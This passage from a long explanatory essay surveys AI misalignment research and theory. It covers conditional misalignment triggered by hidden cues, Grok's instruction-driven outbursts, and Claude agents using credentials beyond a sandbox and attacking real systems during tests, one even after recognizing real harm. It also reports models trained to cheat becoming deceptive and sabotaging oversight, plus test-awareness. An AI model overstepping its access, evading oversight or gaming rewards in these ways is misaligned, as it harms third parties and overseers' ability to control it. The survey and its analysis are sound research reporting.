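However, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Conditional misalignment* that such a remedy can hide the problem instead of removing it. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were malicious. When they instructed the model to format its answers as Python strings, a format resembling the code in its training, 22.3% of its answers to the same questions were malicious. Models trained first on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 good examples could also pass the standard test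 but misbehave when a prompt contained a reminder of code.

In another experiment, every fish recipe contained a poisonous ingredient and all the other recipes were safe. When fish recipes made up 20% of the training set, GPT-4o gave no malicious answers to the ordinary questions. But when "I feel bored on a road trip" became "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were malicious. A developer who didn't know about the fish recipes would have had little reason to test fishing trips. The lack of malicious answers to ordinary questions is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe on all inputs. Theorems on eliciting bad behaviour raise a similar concern more generally.

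Researchers still dispute the strength and cause of the effect. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that it depends heavily on minor properties of the training data. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to correct a model's behavior almost immediately, mostly because their answers differed in length from those in the bad examples. Once the lengths matched, the researchers could make a model misbehave and recover repeatedly. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on the test questions before the narrow training could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. This fits the idea that training strengthens tendencies a model already has, although it doesn't show that those tendencies take the form of characters.

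In the broader comparison by Domingues and colleagues, the size of the effect depended heavily on the model. Averaged over all 13 training sets, the shift was 0.565 for Mistral's Ministral-3-14B and 0.306 for Llama 3.3. It was only 0.079 for Google's Gemma-4-31B and 0.001 for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, the two newest models. Larger models weren't consistently better or worse than smaller ones.

These results don't prove that newer models are resistant. The training method changes only some parts of each network. Because Qwen3.8 has an unusual design, the method leaves most of its components that pass information between tokens unchanged, which Domingues and colleagues think may explain its near-zero score. Gemma-4's average is low, but it shifted by 0.425 on deception. Ministral, at the other extreme, became less capable in training, so some of its apparent misbehaviour may be simple error. Each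 model was also trained only once on each training set.

Even when trained on the original insecure code, these eight models averaged 0% on the original eight questions, though discrimination still increased by 0.18. Betley and colleagues' 20% is therefore a result for one model and one training procedure, and a low score on their questions doesn't rule out other kinds of harm.

### Changed instructions

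A chatbot's operator usually adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Changing these instructions can alter the model's behaviour immediately, without new training. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. xAI said someone had changed the system prompt without authorization, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

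Grok's behavior that July is a less clear case. For several hours it posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update to the software around the model. The update was active for 16 hours and, according to xAI, restored old instructions that told Grok not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. The company said the cause was independent of the underlying model.

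The trouble followed a change in the instructions, which supports xAI's account. But xAI did not ask for antisemitism in the instructions it published. The model responded to a request for bluntness by praising Hitler, partly because it copied extremist posts, and a more robust model would have responded to the same request differently. xAI also chose to let the bot post publicly without a check on its output. An attacker can redirect a model in much the same way by hiding text in a document, and protecting against that depends partly on system design.

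### Agents that overstep their limits

With agents, the harm can come from an action, such as using a password without permission. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Claude Fable, but it is available only to approved organizations because it lacks Fable's strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Testers placed Mythos 5.2 in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computing environment. It used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the test scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

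This is a large improvement, but 3.1% is still about one scenario in 32. The figure is an average over scenarios designed to provoke misbehaviour, so it doesn't measure the rate in ordinary use. Suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's outputs than in those of other recent Claude models, which makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during tests of the models' hacking ability. According to their prompts, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents in an initial search of about 141,000 transcripts and the fourth in a set that this search had missed.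 A later search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious, although it relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged.

The false instruction and the faulty configuration were human errors, but they don't fully excuse the models. In the incident involving Mythos 5, the model repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, although the environment contained clear evidence that it wasn't. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make the real setting more obvious, the model acknowledged a greater risk of real harm and attacked anyway. Anthropic judged the models' actions misaligned but narrow, because the models never stopped trying to solve their assigned exercises.

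### Is a model's rationality only an imitation?

*We Shouldn't Expect AI to Ever be Fully Rational* concludes from Bing's outbursts that language models' rationality is real but brittle, because a model that is imitating good reasoning might begin to imitate something else at any moment. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text and doesn't directly reward accurate beliefs or success in reaching goals. A model that learns chess from written games, for example, gets the same reward for predicting the loser's moves as for predicting the winner's. A model that reasons well does so because it has learned to imitate people who reason well, but it has also learned to imitate people who are angry or confused.

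The main worry in the post is that a capable model could adopt a harmful goal for no good reason and then pursue it intelligently. For instance, an insult might lead it to imitate an angry AI from fiction and break into a military network. The post doesn't claim that this is the greatest danger, and notes that emotional tendencies seemed fairly easy to train out.

One commenter objected that perfect rationality isn't computable, so no AI could ever have had it and the post's conclusion is unsurprising. This is correct, but the post is about large, sudden failures rather than small departures from an ideal. Another commenter thought that systems trained mainly by reinforcement were still the greater threat. The author replied that such systems were unlikely to reach general intelligence soon, partly because most investment was going into language models.

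A third objection held that a model's rationality lies in the quality of the procedures it uses to solve problems. On this view, pretraining builds most of these procedures, later training only affects which of them show up in the output, and a model that sometimes fails still has its abilities. The author conceded the point about definitions but not the practical one, because users have to deal with the output.

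The strongest objection was that predicting text can require more than imitation. Writers often give a result without showing how they reached it. To predict that result, a model has to work it out somehow, and its method may not resemble human reasoning at all. GPT-4 could already do some complicated reasoning without writing out the steps. If a model has its own methods, its rationality may be less brittle than the post assumes. The post's author replied that models would fail in fewer ways as they improved, but that the number would not necessarily fall to zero.

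The argument's premise is now partly out of date. Developers train current models with reinforcement learning that rewards them when a proof is correct or a program passes its tests, so the training directly rewards reaching a goal. The post mentions this kind of training in a footnote but describes it as far removed from the chatbots of its day. A model that proves an open conjecture isn't copying an existing proof, and where success can be checked, good reasoning is no longer just a by-product of predicting text.

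Reinforcement hasn't replaced the imitated characters, though. Wang and colleagues also trained o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. The model received only scores, with no bad answers to copy, yet it became broadly malicious in several fields. In its written reasoning, it sometimes adopted a different identity, such as a "bad boy persona". The researchers suggest that the reward had drawn on a character already present in the model. Lu and colleagues' work on the assistant axis supports the idea that such characters come from pretraining, because they found nearly the same main directions in a base model as in its post-trained version.

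Rewarding success also leads to failures that the post didn't foresee. When Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real programming problems, the models became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, though they didn't become malicious in general. In Anthropic's four incidents, the models kept working on the assigned exercise after they should have stopped, without showing anger or switching to some arbitrary goal. This behavior is closer to the single-minded goal-seeking that the post considered unlikely in language models.

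## What mathematics rules out and what it leaves possible

The failures described so far come from particular models and training methods, so better ones might avoid them. Several theorems seem to show that no model can avoid them completely. The proofs are valid, but how much the theorems matter depends on what counts as an error, which inputs are allowed and who chooses them.

### A truth constructed to defeat every model

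Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, treat a language model as a computable function that always finishes and gives an answer to any question. They assume that each question has exactly one correct answer and count any other output as a hallucination. This formal definition is much broader than the usual meaning, because it includes wrong sums and the answer "I don't know".

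The proof uses a method that Georg Cantor invented in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a table in which each row is a model, each column is a question, and each cell holds that model's answer to that question. In this small example, all the answers are numbers.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **4** | 7 | 1 |
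| Model B | 5 | **2** | 1 |
| Model C | 9 | 3 | **6** |
| Constructed truth | 5 | 3 | 7 |

We construct the true answers by going down the table's diagonal and adding 1 to each answer. Model A answers 4 to the first question, so the true answer is 5. Model B answers 2 to the second, so the true answer is 3. Every model is then wrong at least once, and the method still works if the table has infinitely many rows and columns. A model can also have a separate row for each stage of its training, so it is still wrong at least once however long it trains.

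A small change to the argument makes every model wrong on infinitely many questions. Each true answer must differ from every answer in its column down to and including the diagonal, rather than only from the diagonal answer. The true answers in the table already meet this condition, so Model A is wrong from the first question on, Model B from the second and Model C from the third.

The argument is weak as a claim about real tasks because it starts with the models and then constructs a truth to contradict them. In real life the truth doesn't depend on the models. For example, a model's answers don't change which cases a court has decided. The theorem shows that for any list of models there is some truth on which they all fail, but not that every model must fail on a particular truth, such as the sums of whole numbers. If the truth is a computable function, then by definition some program gets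 every answer right.

The theorem rules out a single training procedure that would produce an error-free model whatever the truth turned out to be. A law firm needs far less than that. The theorem doesn't show that hallucination is impossible to eliminate in the real world, because the truth constructed in the proof need not resemble anything people ask about. Xu and colleagues conclude otherwise, on the grounds that their formal world is part of the real one. They do accept that the theorem doesn't apply to models that can consult outside sources, such as a database, because these models learn about the truth from more than training examples.

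Some of their other results don't depend on the order of choices, because they concern specific tasks that take too long. One such task is listing every string of length n made from two letters. There are 2^n of these, which is more than 10^15 when n = 50, so no model whose running time grows only polynomially with n can write out the whole list for every n. People and ordinary computers have the same limitation, and the sensible response is to explain that the list is too long.

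### Systems that never err and systems that rarely do

Kalai and colleagues counter the claim that false statements are inevitable with a system that combines a database of answers with a calculator. It can look up the chemical symbol for gold or work out 3 + 8, and it outputs "I don't know" for any question the database and calculator can't answer. As long as the database is correct, this gives a worst-case guarantee that the system never makes a false statement on any input.

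This doesn't contradict the theorem, because Xu and colleagues' formal definition counts "I don't know" as an error. In their discussion, though, they accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and claim only that a model that answers some unseen questions must be wrong in some possible world. The calculator answers sums it has never seen, so it would be wrong if the "truth" were defined so that 3 + 8 is 12, but it is right every time in ordinary arithmetic.

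The drawback is that this system handles fewer tasks, since it can't summarize a contract or suggest an argument. It isn't a calibrated base model, so the lower bound based on facts that appear only once in training doesn't apply to it.

In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) strengthen the diagonal argument by constructing a single truth on which every computable model is wrong infinitely often. But they prove that, for any truth, a suitable training method can make the total probability of an error as small as anyone likes.

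These two results are compatible because an infinite set can have a tiny probability. Suppose half of the prompts users send are one word long, a quarter are two words long, an eighth are three words long, and so on. Infinitely many possible prompts have more than 20 words, but they make up only about one in a million of the prompts sent. A model could fail on all of them and still have a very low error rate.

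The proof assumes that every question has at least one acceptable answer and that the training questions are independent draws from the same source as users' questions. It also assumes that all the training answers are acceptable, although Suzuki and colleagues note that the argument essentially still works if the most frequent answer to each question is acceptable. There must also be enough training data, and the developer can't know in advance how much is enough without some information about how long users' questions tend to be. Without that information, for any training method and any fixed amount of data, there is some set of acceptable answers and some source of questions for which the model is wrong at least half the time on average.

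The proof makes no assumptions about grammar or meaning, and its training method is rote memorization. The model stores the answers in its training data and returns a blank for any question it hasn't seen. With enough data, it will have seen almost every question that is at all likely to come up. But to cover questions of 20 characters, the theorem requires more examples than there are 20-character strings made from the 26 letters and a space, which is about 4 × 10^28. The number of examples grows exponentially with the length of the question, and Suzuki and colleagues show that a cleverer method can't avoid this in the worst case unless it relies on special properties of natural language.

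They conclude that if hallucination is a problem in practice, the cause must lie in the data or the training method rather than in the diagonal argument. This is correct, but training might require more data than the world will ever contain. The positive theorem also gives only a statistical guarantee, so it no longer holds after a distribution shift and doesn't protect against an attacker who searches for the rare inputs on which the model fails.

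### How much a system can answer without error

The database and calculator avoid errors by abstaining on nearly everything. In *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability*, Imamura (2026) considers how much an error-free system could answer. The system answers "yes", "no" or "abstain", and only a wrong "yes" or "no" counts as an error.

Imamura's main example, from mathematical logic, starts with a consistent set of axioms for arithmetic with addition and multiplication. The axioms prove some statements and refute others, and Gödel showed that there are also statements they neither prove nor refute. No computer program can answer "yes" to every provable statement, "no" to every refutable one, and give some response, whatever it is, to all the rest.

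The obvious method is to search through all possible proofs. If a statement has a proof or a refutation, the search will eventually find it, but if it has neither, the search will go on forever. The program therefore needs a rule for when to stop, and any such rule will sometimes end the search before it finds a proof that exists.

A classical argument shows that even a cleverer program must fail on some statement. For any such program, logicians can construct a statement G that means "the program does not answer 'yes' to G". The axioms are strong enough to prove what a given program outputs on a given input. If the program answers "yes", the axioms prove that it did, which refutes G, so the right answer was "no". If it answers "no" or abstains, the axioms prove that it didn't answer "yes", which proves G, so the right answer was "yes".

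Imamura applies classical computability theory to abstention and doesn't claim a new theorem. The theory implies that a system can avoid errors in such a domain only by leaving some answerable questions unanswered. A program that searches for an hour and abstains if it finds no answer is never wrong, and it can still answer more questions if it has a day.

The theorem does not apply to some domains. For example, a program can correctly decide every statement about whole numbers that uses addition but not multiplication, a theory called Presburger arithmetic. Xu and colleagues still list this theory among their difficult problems, because the time needed to decide a statement of length n can grow as fast as 2^(2^(cn)), where c is a positive constant. A program that decides every statement correctly is therefore possible in principle, but in practice it would take too long on long statements.

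Most of the trade-offs developers face between abstention and coverage arise because models can't separate the questions they would get right from those they would get wrong, not because the questions are undecidable. Jev had this problem in Demir's test, where every legal question on which it abstained was decidable. A better model could improve both abstention and coverage.

### Correct answers and the full range of answers

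A system can also avoid errors by giving only a narrow range of safe outputs. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, study this possibility with a game. An adversary secretly picks a language from a known list. Here a "language" is any infinite set of strings, and the strings in it are the correct outputs. At each step the adversary reveals a string from the language, and it must eventually reveal every one. A generator then has to produce a new string that is also in the language, and it gets no feedback. The generator wins if, after some finite number of steps, it never makes another error.

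Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that a single algorithm can win this game for every countable list of languages, meaning any list, finite or infinite, whose languages can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is surprising because Mark Gold showed in 1967 that no algorithm can, in general, work out which language the adversary has picked.

An example shows how one task can be possible and the other impossible. Suppose that one candidate language is the set of all integers, and each of the others consists of some integer and every integer above it. If the adversary has revealed 0, 1, −1, 2 and −2, the generator can't determine whether the language stops at −2 or continues downward forever, but it can always produce another correct number by adding 1 to the largest so far.

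This generator never makes an error, but it also never produces a negative number, even if the language contains all of them. Researchers call this loss of range "mode collapse". A generator is broad if it could eventually produce any string in the language that hasn't appeared yet. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) proves that, for most lists of candidates, no generator in a large class that includes next-token predictors can be both correct and broad.

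An example with the integers shows why. The adversary reveals −2 and more and more of the numbers above it, and waits until the generator can no longer produce anything below −2. If that never happens, the language can be "−2 and above", and the generator always remains able to produce numbers outside it. If it does happen, the adversary reveals −3 and repeats the process. If it happens every time, the language is all the integers, and the generator has repeatedly been unable to produce some of them.

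Kalavasis and colleagues also showed that a generator can be both correct and broad for any countable list of languages if it sees examples of strings that are not in the target language. In the integer game, learning that −3 is not in the language settles the matter immediately. They suggest that feedback in post-training could provide this kind of information to real models. Related theorems show that negative examples also make it possible to detect errors.

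The conflict is also less severe under a less strict measure of breadth. Kleinberg and Wei put the strings of a language in a fixed order and measured the share that the generator eventually produces. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) reports that one algorithm covers half of the language for every countable list and makes only a finite number of errors. Half is the best possible, because the adversary can reveal the other half before the generator produces it.

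Avoiding errors conflicts with covering the language again when the generator has to meet deadlines. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (Ganju, McVoy and colleagues, 2026) ranks strings by plausibility and counts each one only if the generator produces it by a deadline, which is later for less plausible strings. For some lists of languages, an adversary can push the coverage of any generator that eventually stops making errors arbitrarily close to zero, however generous the deadlines are. To be sure of avoiding errors, the generator has to stay within a small language that fits everything revealed so far. By the time the adversary reveals that the true language is larger, many deadlines have passed.

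A generator can still cover half of the language on time if it keeps making errors at a rate that falls towards zero. This works only if the deadlines grow faster than linearly with a string's rank. If the string ranked i is due by step i², for example, the error rate after t steps has to be roughly 1/√t or more, because a generator that makes fewer errors is too cautious to cover half the language on time. Ignoring a constant factor, that is 1% after 10,000 steps and 0.1% after a million.

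Panigrahi and colleagues study uncountable collections of languages, which are too large to put in a numbered list. For any error rate above zero, they construct a collection that an algorithm can generate with that error rate but no lower. They also construct a collection in which, for every algorithm, there is a language for which it never produces a correct string. These results probably matter little in practice, because the languages that computer programs can define are countable.

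The positive results are also far from practical use. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm eventually stops making errors, but unless the list of candidates is finite, no fixed number of examples is guaranteed to be enough. Their theorem therefore gives no assurance to a user who asks a question today.

### The cost of perfect coherence

A model's beliefs can also conflict with each other, and checking that they don't can take an enormous amount of computation. One way to check is to write out a truth table, which has a line for every combination of true and false, and look for a line on which all the beliefs are true. Two independent propositions need 4 lines, ten need 1,024, and 138 need about 3.5 × 10^41. In his 1986 book *Minimal Rationality*, the philosopher Christopher Cherniak imagined a computer that could check each line in the time light takes to cross a proton. It wouldn't finish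 the table for 138 propositions in 20 billion years.

Truth tables are slow. Modern programs called SAT solvers can often tell whether formulas with millions of variables are consistent, because they skip nearly all of the table's lines. But nobody has found a method that is fast in every case. Xu and colleagues list the problem of deciding whether one statement follows from another as co-NP-complete in the simplest logic, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P equals NP, which is an open question. In first-order logic, which adds words like "all" and "some", no algorithm can solve every case, however long it runs.

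Probabilities make the problem harder. If the 138 propositions were as independent as coin tosses, the probability of a complicated statement about them would be the share of lines on which it is true. A program would have to count those lines instead of just finding one. Real propositions depend on each other, and researchers often represent the connections as a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows, for example, that smoking affects the risk of heart disease. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating exact probabilities in these networks is NP-hard, so a method that was fast in every case would also solve the consistency problem. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that approximating the probabilities to a fixed accuracy can be just as hard. The calculation is easy for many networks, though, especially those shaped like a tree.

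Cherniak concluded that perfect consistency is the wrong standard for any finite agent. A minimally rational agent makes some of the inferences that would be useful to it and removes some of the inconsistencies in its beliefs. This is a reasonable standard for language models too, and they can fail it. Computational hardness doesn't excuse the mismatched risks that models gave in Yamin and colleagues' medical study, because checking them takes one line of arithmetic.

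Scott Garrabrant and colleagues showed in *Logical Induction* (2016) that a program can approach perfect coherence over time. Their algorithm gives every mathematical statement a probability, which it revises each day as another program proves more theorems. The probabilities work like prices in a betting market, where a ticket on a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. The algorithm sets the prices so that no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

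Suppose the prices of a statement and its opposite always added up to $0.90. A trader could buy both tickets every day and make a guaranteed 10 cents each time, so the algorithm can't keep setting such prices forever. In the limit, the prices are coherent, and they reach 1 for every provable statement and 0 for every refutable one. The algorithm also learns sensible probabilities for things it hasn't had time to calculate, such as a particular digit of π. If the digits have no pattern that a fast strategy could exploit, it should eventually give each of the ten possibilities a probability of about 10%.

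On any particular day, however, the prices may be inconsistent. No program can calculate how long to wait before a given price is close to its final value. If one could, a system could wait that long, then answer "yes" if the price was above one half and "no" otherwise. The system would be right about every provable and every refutable statement, which the example of G shows is impossible. The algorithm is also far too slow to use. It shows that gradual coherence is possible, but it doesn't provide a way to make a language model coherent by a certain date.

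### Whether rare behaviour can always be elicited

Coherent beliefs would not by themselves prevent harmful behaviour. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that if training makes a bad behaviour rare but doesn't remove it, there will always be a prompt that brings it out. They score every sentence on a scale from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good, and describe the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

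P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

The source P₋ tends to behave badly and P₊ tends to behave well. The weight α is the share of P₋ before the model receives a prompt. A prompt changes the weights, much as new evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses.

The theorem assumes that the bad source's average score never rises above some negative number γ. It then shows that, for any small positive ε, a prompt exists after which the whole model's average score for the next sentence is below γ + ε. The number of sentences that such a prompt needs is at most about

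(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / β

where β measures how different the two sources are, sentence by sentence. Because of the logarithm, making the bad source much rarer provides little extra protection. If β is 10, cutting α from one in a million to one in a billion adds only about 0.7 sentences to the bound.

The theorem requires more than a positive probability of the behaviour, although Wolf and colleagues summarize it as applying to any behaviour that has one. Under that summary it would cover nearly everything, since most models give every string a positive probability, as *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) points out. But if each sentence a model writes has a one-in-a-million chance of being abusive, whatever text came before, then abuse is always possible and no prompt makes it more likely, so the theorem does not apply.

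The theorem doesn't apply to that model because the theorem's assumptions are stronger than the summary suggests. The bad source must have a fixed weight above zero and must keep behaving badly on average after every possible prompt. It must also stay distinguishable from the good source, however long the text becomes. The imaginary model has no such source, because its abusive sentences are isolated accidents.

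Real models are probably somewhere in between. The "toxic persona" feature that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-4o suggests that bad behaviour comes partly from a distinct character. Wolf and colleagues' experiments used Llama 2 models, which are now old. They couldn't extract a bad source from the model, so they trained a copy to behave badly as a substitute. The chat model's behaviour moved towards the copy's roughly as the theory predicted. They also estimated that β was about five times larger for the chat model than for the base model, so they conjectured that post-training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to isolate.

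The theorem applies only to a model with fixed parameters and unadjusted internal activations, and it guarantees misbehaviour only in the next sentence the model writes. A strict limit on prompt length could in principle help. Generating n replies and picking the best adds only log(n)/β to the bound, but this method must return one of the replies, whereas a separate checker could reject them all. The theorem is most relevant to deliberate attacks, because a prompt that causes misbehaviour can exist even if ordinary users would rarely write it.

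### What finite tests can establish

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, makes a broader argument in the 2024 paper *"Interpretability" and "Alignment" Are Fool's Errands*. Arvan argues that a language model is so complex that researchers must learn what it does mainly by observing it, and that any finite set of observations fits infinitely many hypotheses about how the model will behave in untested conditions. Arvan concludes that nobody can reliably align a model with human values, and that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment, however much evidence researchers collect.

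The argument draws on a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call something "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit the hypothesis that all emeralds are green and the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue equally well. Similarly, every test a model has passed fits both the hypothesis that it behaves well and the hypothesis that it does so only until next March.

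The argument is right that, for any finite set of tests, some possible model passes them all and does something terrible on another input. This kind of failure has also occurred in practice. Dubiński and colleagues' model gave no malicious answers to the ordinary test questions but gave some when a question mentioned a fishing trip.

Counting hypotheses doesn't tell us how likely they are, just as the infinite number of possible prompts over 20 words long doesn't make such prompts common. So even if far more misaligned functions than aligned ones fit the evidence, as Arvan argues, it doesn't follow that misalignment is more probable. The same reasoning would imply that a pocket calculator will probably fail tomorrow. Training favours some of the functions that fit the tests over others, and researchers have to investigate how strongly it favours good behaviour in untested conditions.

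Arvan also requires alignment to hold over an unlimited range of future conditions, which is a very high standard. A developer who accepts a small probability of failure on requests from a stated source can learn a great deal from a random sample of those requests. The sample only has to rule out hypotheses that predict frequent failures, not every strange hypothesis.

Evidence about how a system will behave can also come from proof. The designers of an adding circuit can prove that it gives the correct sum for every input, but nobody has a comparable proof that a large language model behaves well. For now, Arvan is right that tests alone can't show that a model will behave well in all conditions, but wrong that they leave misbehaviour more likely than not.

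## What training can and cannot secure

Every training step adjusts parameters that the model uses for all prompts, so training on one set of questions changes its answers to others. Developers rely on this because they can train on only a tiny share of the inputs a model will receive. But nothing in the procedure determines how far an improvement will generalize, so researchers have to test the model on inputs unlike those used in training.

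Most of the methods below use reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and an algorithm makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be another model or a program that compares answers with a key.

### Rewards for accurate confidence

The usual reward for checkable tasks is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 along with its answer, and use the reward

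reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99. A wrong one earns −0.81 with 90% confidence and −0.01 with 10%.

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The average score is highest when the stated confidence, q, equals the chance of being right, p, and it is then p². A model with a 70% chance of being right scores 0.49 on average if it states 70% confidence, but only 0.40 if it states 100%. Because p² rises with p, the model also scores highest by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

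Some other penalties for bad confidence estimates would reward a model for answering wrongly on purpose. One common penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If the model has a 50% chance of being right and says so, it earns an average of 0.5 for correctness minus a penalty of 0.69, or −0.19. If it deliberately gives a wrong answer and reports zero confidence, it earns 0.

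Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on similar questions and on six unfamiliar question sets covering trivia, common sense, science and mathematics.

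| | Accuracy, familiar | Calibration error, familiar | Ranking, familiar | Accuracy, new | Calibration error, new | Ranking, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Usual reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Confidence reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten groups of answers sorted by confidence. The ranking score is the chance that a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, and a score of 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

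On familiar questions, the new reward almost eliminated the calibration error and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. On unfamiliar questions, the error was less than half as large as with the usual reward, but seven times as large as on familiar questions. The ranking score hardly changed, so the model was still about as good at telling its stronger answers from its weaker ones, but its overall level of confidence was wrong. A company could correct that level by checking a sample of answers from its own work, although the correction would hold only for similar work. The ranking was also far from perfect, and on unfamiliar questions the model sometimes assigned high confidence to several answers that could not all be right.

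This method doesn't make the model refuse questions, so they go unanswered only when a developer withholds answers below some confidence level. With an average error of 21 points, a cutoff of 80% could let through answers that are right only about 60% of the time. The method also makes answers longer. Answers to the familiar questions averaged 249 tokens, compared with 92 under the usual reward, because the model included an analysis of its uncertainty. Without the analysis, the trained model used 113 tokens and had a calibration error of 0.09.

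Better calibration may also come with lower accuracy. In a version trained on mathematics, Damani and colleagues first had the model imitate 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written by a stronger model. On unfamiliar subjects, this gave the best calibration of any method, with an error of 0.18, but accuracy fell to 43.8%, from 47.8% before any training. Accuracy was 50.9% with the confidence reward alone.

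### Learning when not to answer

Another approach includes abstention in the reward. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) uses an adjustable penalty λ for wrong answers. As with the penalties proposed for tests, guessing raises the expected reward only when the model's confidence is above λ/(1 + λ). The researchers train one answering policy for each penalty, so a hospital could choose a more cautious policy than a quiz website would.

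A developer can also reward the model for saying "I don't know". If a right answer earns 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention r, abstaining has the higher expected reward whenever confidence is below (1 + r)/2. Setting r to 0.2 puts the threshold at 60%, so the model should abstain even when it has a 59% chance of being right. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing accuracy, particularly in larger models.

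It is much less certain that a model trained this way will abstain sensibly on a new kind of question. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied questions about facts that change over time. Each question came with a document, and some had no correct answer. One asked who was married to the actress Anna Karina from 1966 to 1967. GPT-4o named Pierre Fabre, although Karina had no husband in those years.

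The experimenters trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to imitate about 2,100 worked solutions from a stronger model, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. Abstaining on an unanswerable question earned 1 point. An answer to an answerable question earned up to 2 points, one for overlap with the correct wording and one for an exact match. Answering an unanswerable question or abstaining on an answerable one earned nothing. The trained model gave exactly the right response to 43.4% of the easier questions, compared with 40.0% for GPT-4o.

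Zhou and colleagues then tested abstention on SQuAD, a set of reading comprehension questions unrelated to dates. The set included 1,531 questions that the accompanying text did not answer.

| Model and training | Correct abstentions | Unnecessary abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, none | 1,266 | 1,047 |
| 1.5 billion, imitation only | 1,052 | 665 |
| 1.5 billion, reinforcement | 11 | 4 |
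| 7 billion, none | 193 | 19 |
| 7 billion, imitation only | 1,062 | 330 |

The untrained small model abstained on so many answerable questions that its high number of correct abstentions isn't very impressive. But reinforcement learning, which was supposed to improve abstention, almost eliminated it. Imitation worked better in the larger model, which made 869 more correct abstentions but also 311 more unnecessary ones.

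Some arithmetic suggests why reinforcement failed. Suppose that a model can't tell which questions are unanswerable, that they make up a share u of the training set, and that its answers to the others earn r points on average. Always abstaining earns u, and always answering earns (1 − u)r, so abstaining pays only if

r < u/(1 − u)

In the easier training set, 12.4% of the questions were unanswerable. Answering was therefore the better choice whenever r was above 0.14, a very low threshold when a perfect answer scores 2. Zhou and colleagues found that the model largely ignored the option to abstain. When they raised the share of unanswerable questions to 50%, the threshold rose to 1 and the model began to abstain on every question. We would expect both results if the model had learned how common unanswerable questions were in training rather than how to recognize one. That would not help it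 on a test with a different share of unanswerable questions.

### Irrelevant changes and difficult questions

Consistency training aims to stop irrelevant details from changing a model's answers. In a simple version, a developer records the model's answer y to a plain prompt x, writes a variant x′ that should not affect the answer, and trains the model to make

−log P(y | x′)

as small as possible. The variant might reword the question or add the user's own mistaken guess. This needs no answer key, which makes it cheap, but it also means that the training copies mistakes along with correct answers. If a model is right on 70 of 100 plain questions, perfect consistency makes it right on the same 70 however users phrase them, and wrong on the same 30.

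Consistency learned in training can carry over unevenly to new cases. When Yamin and colleagues used a related method to train models to make coherent decisions, it worked well on new subjects but much less well on new ways of framing a decision.

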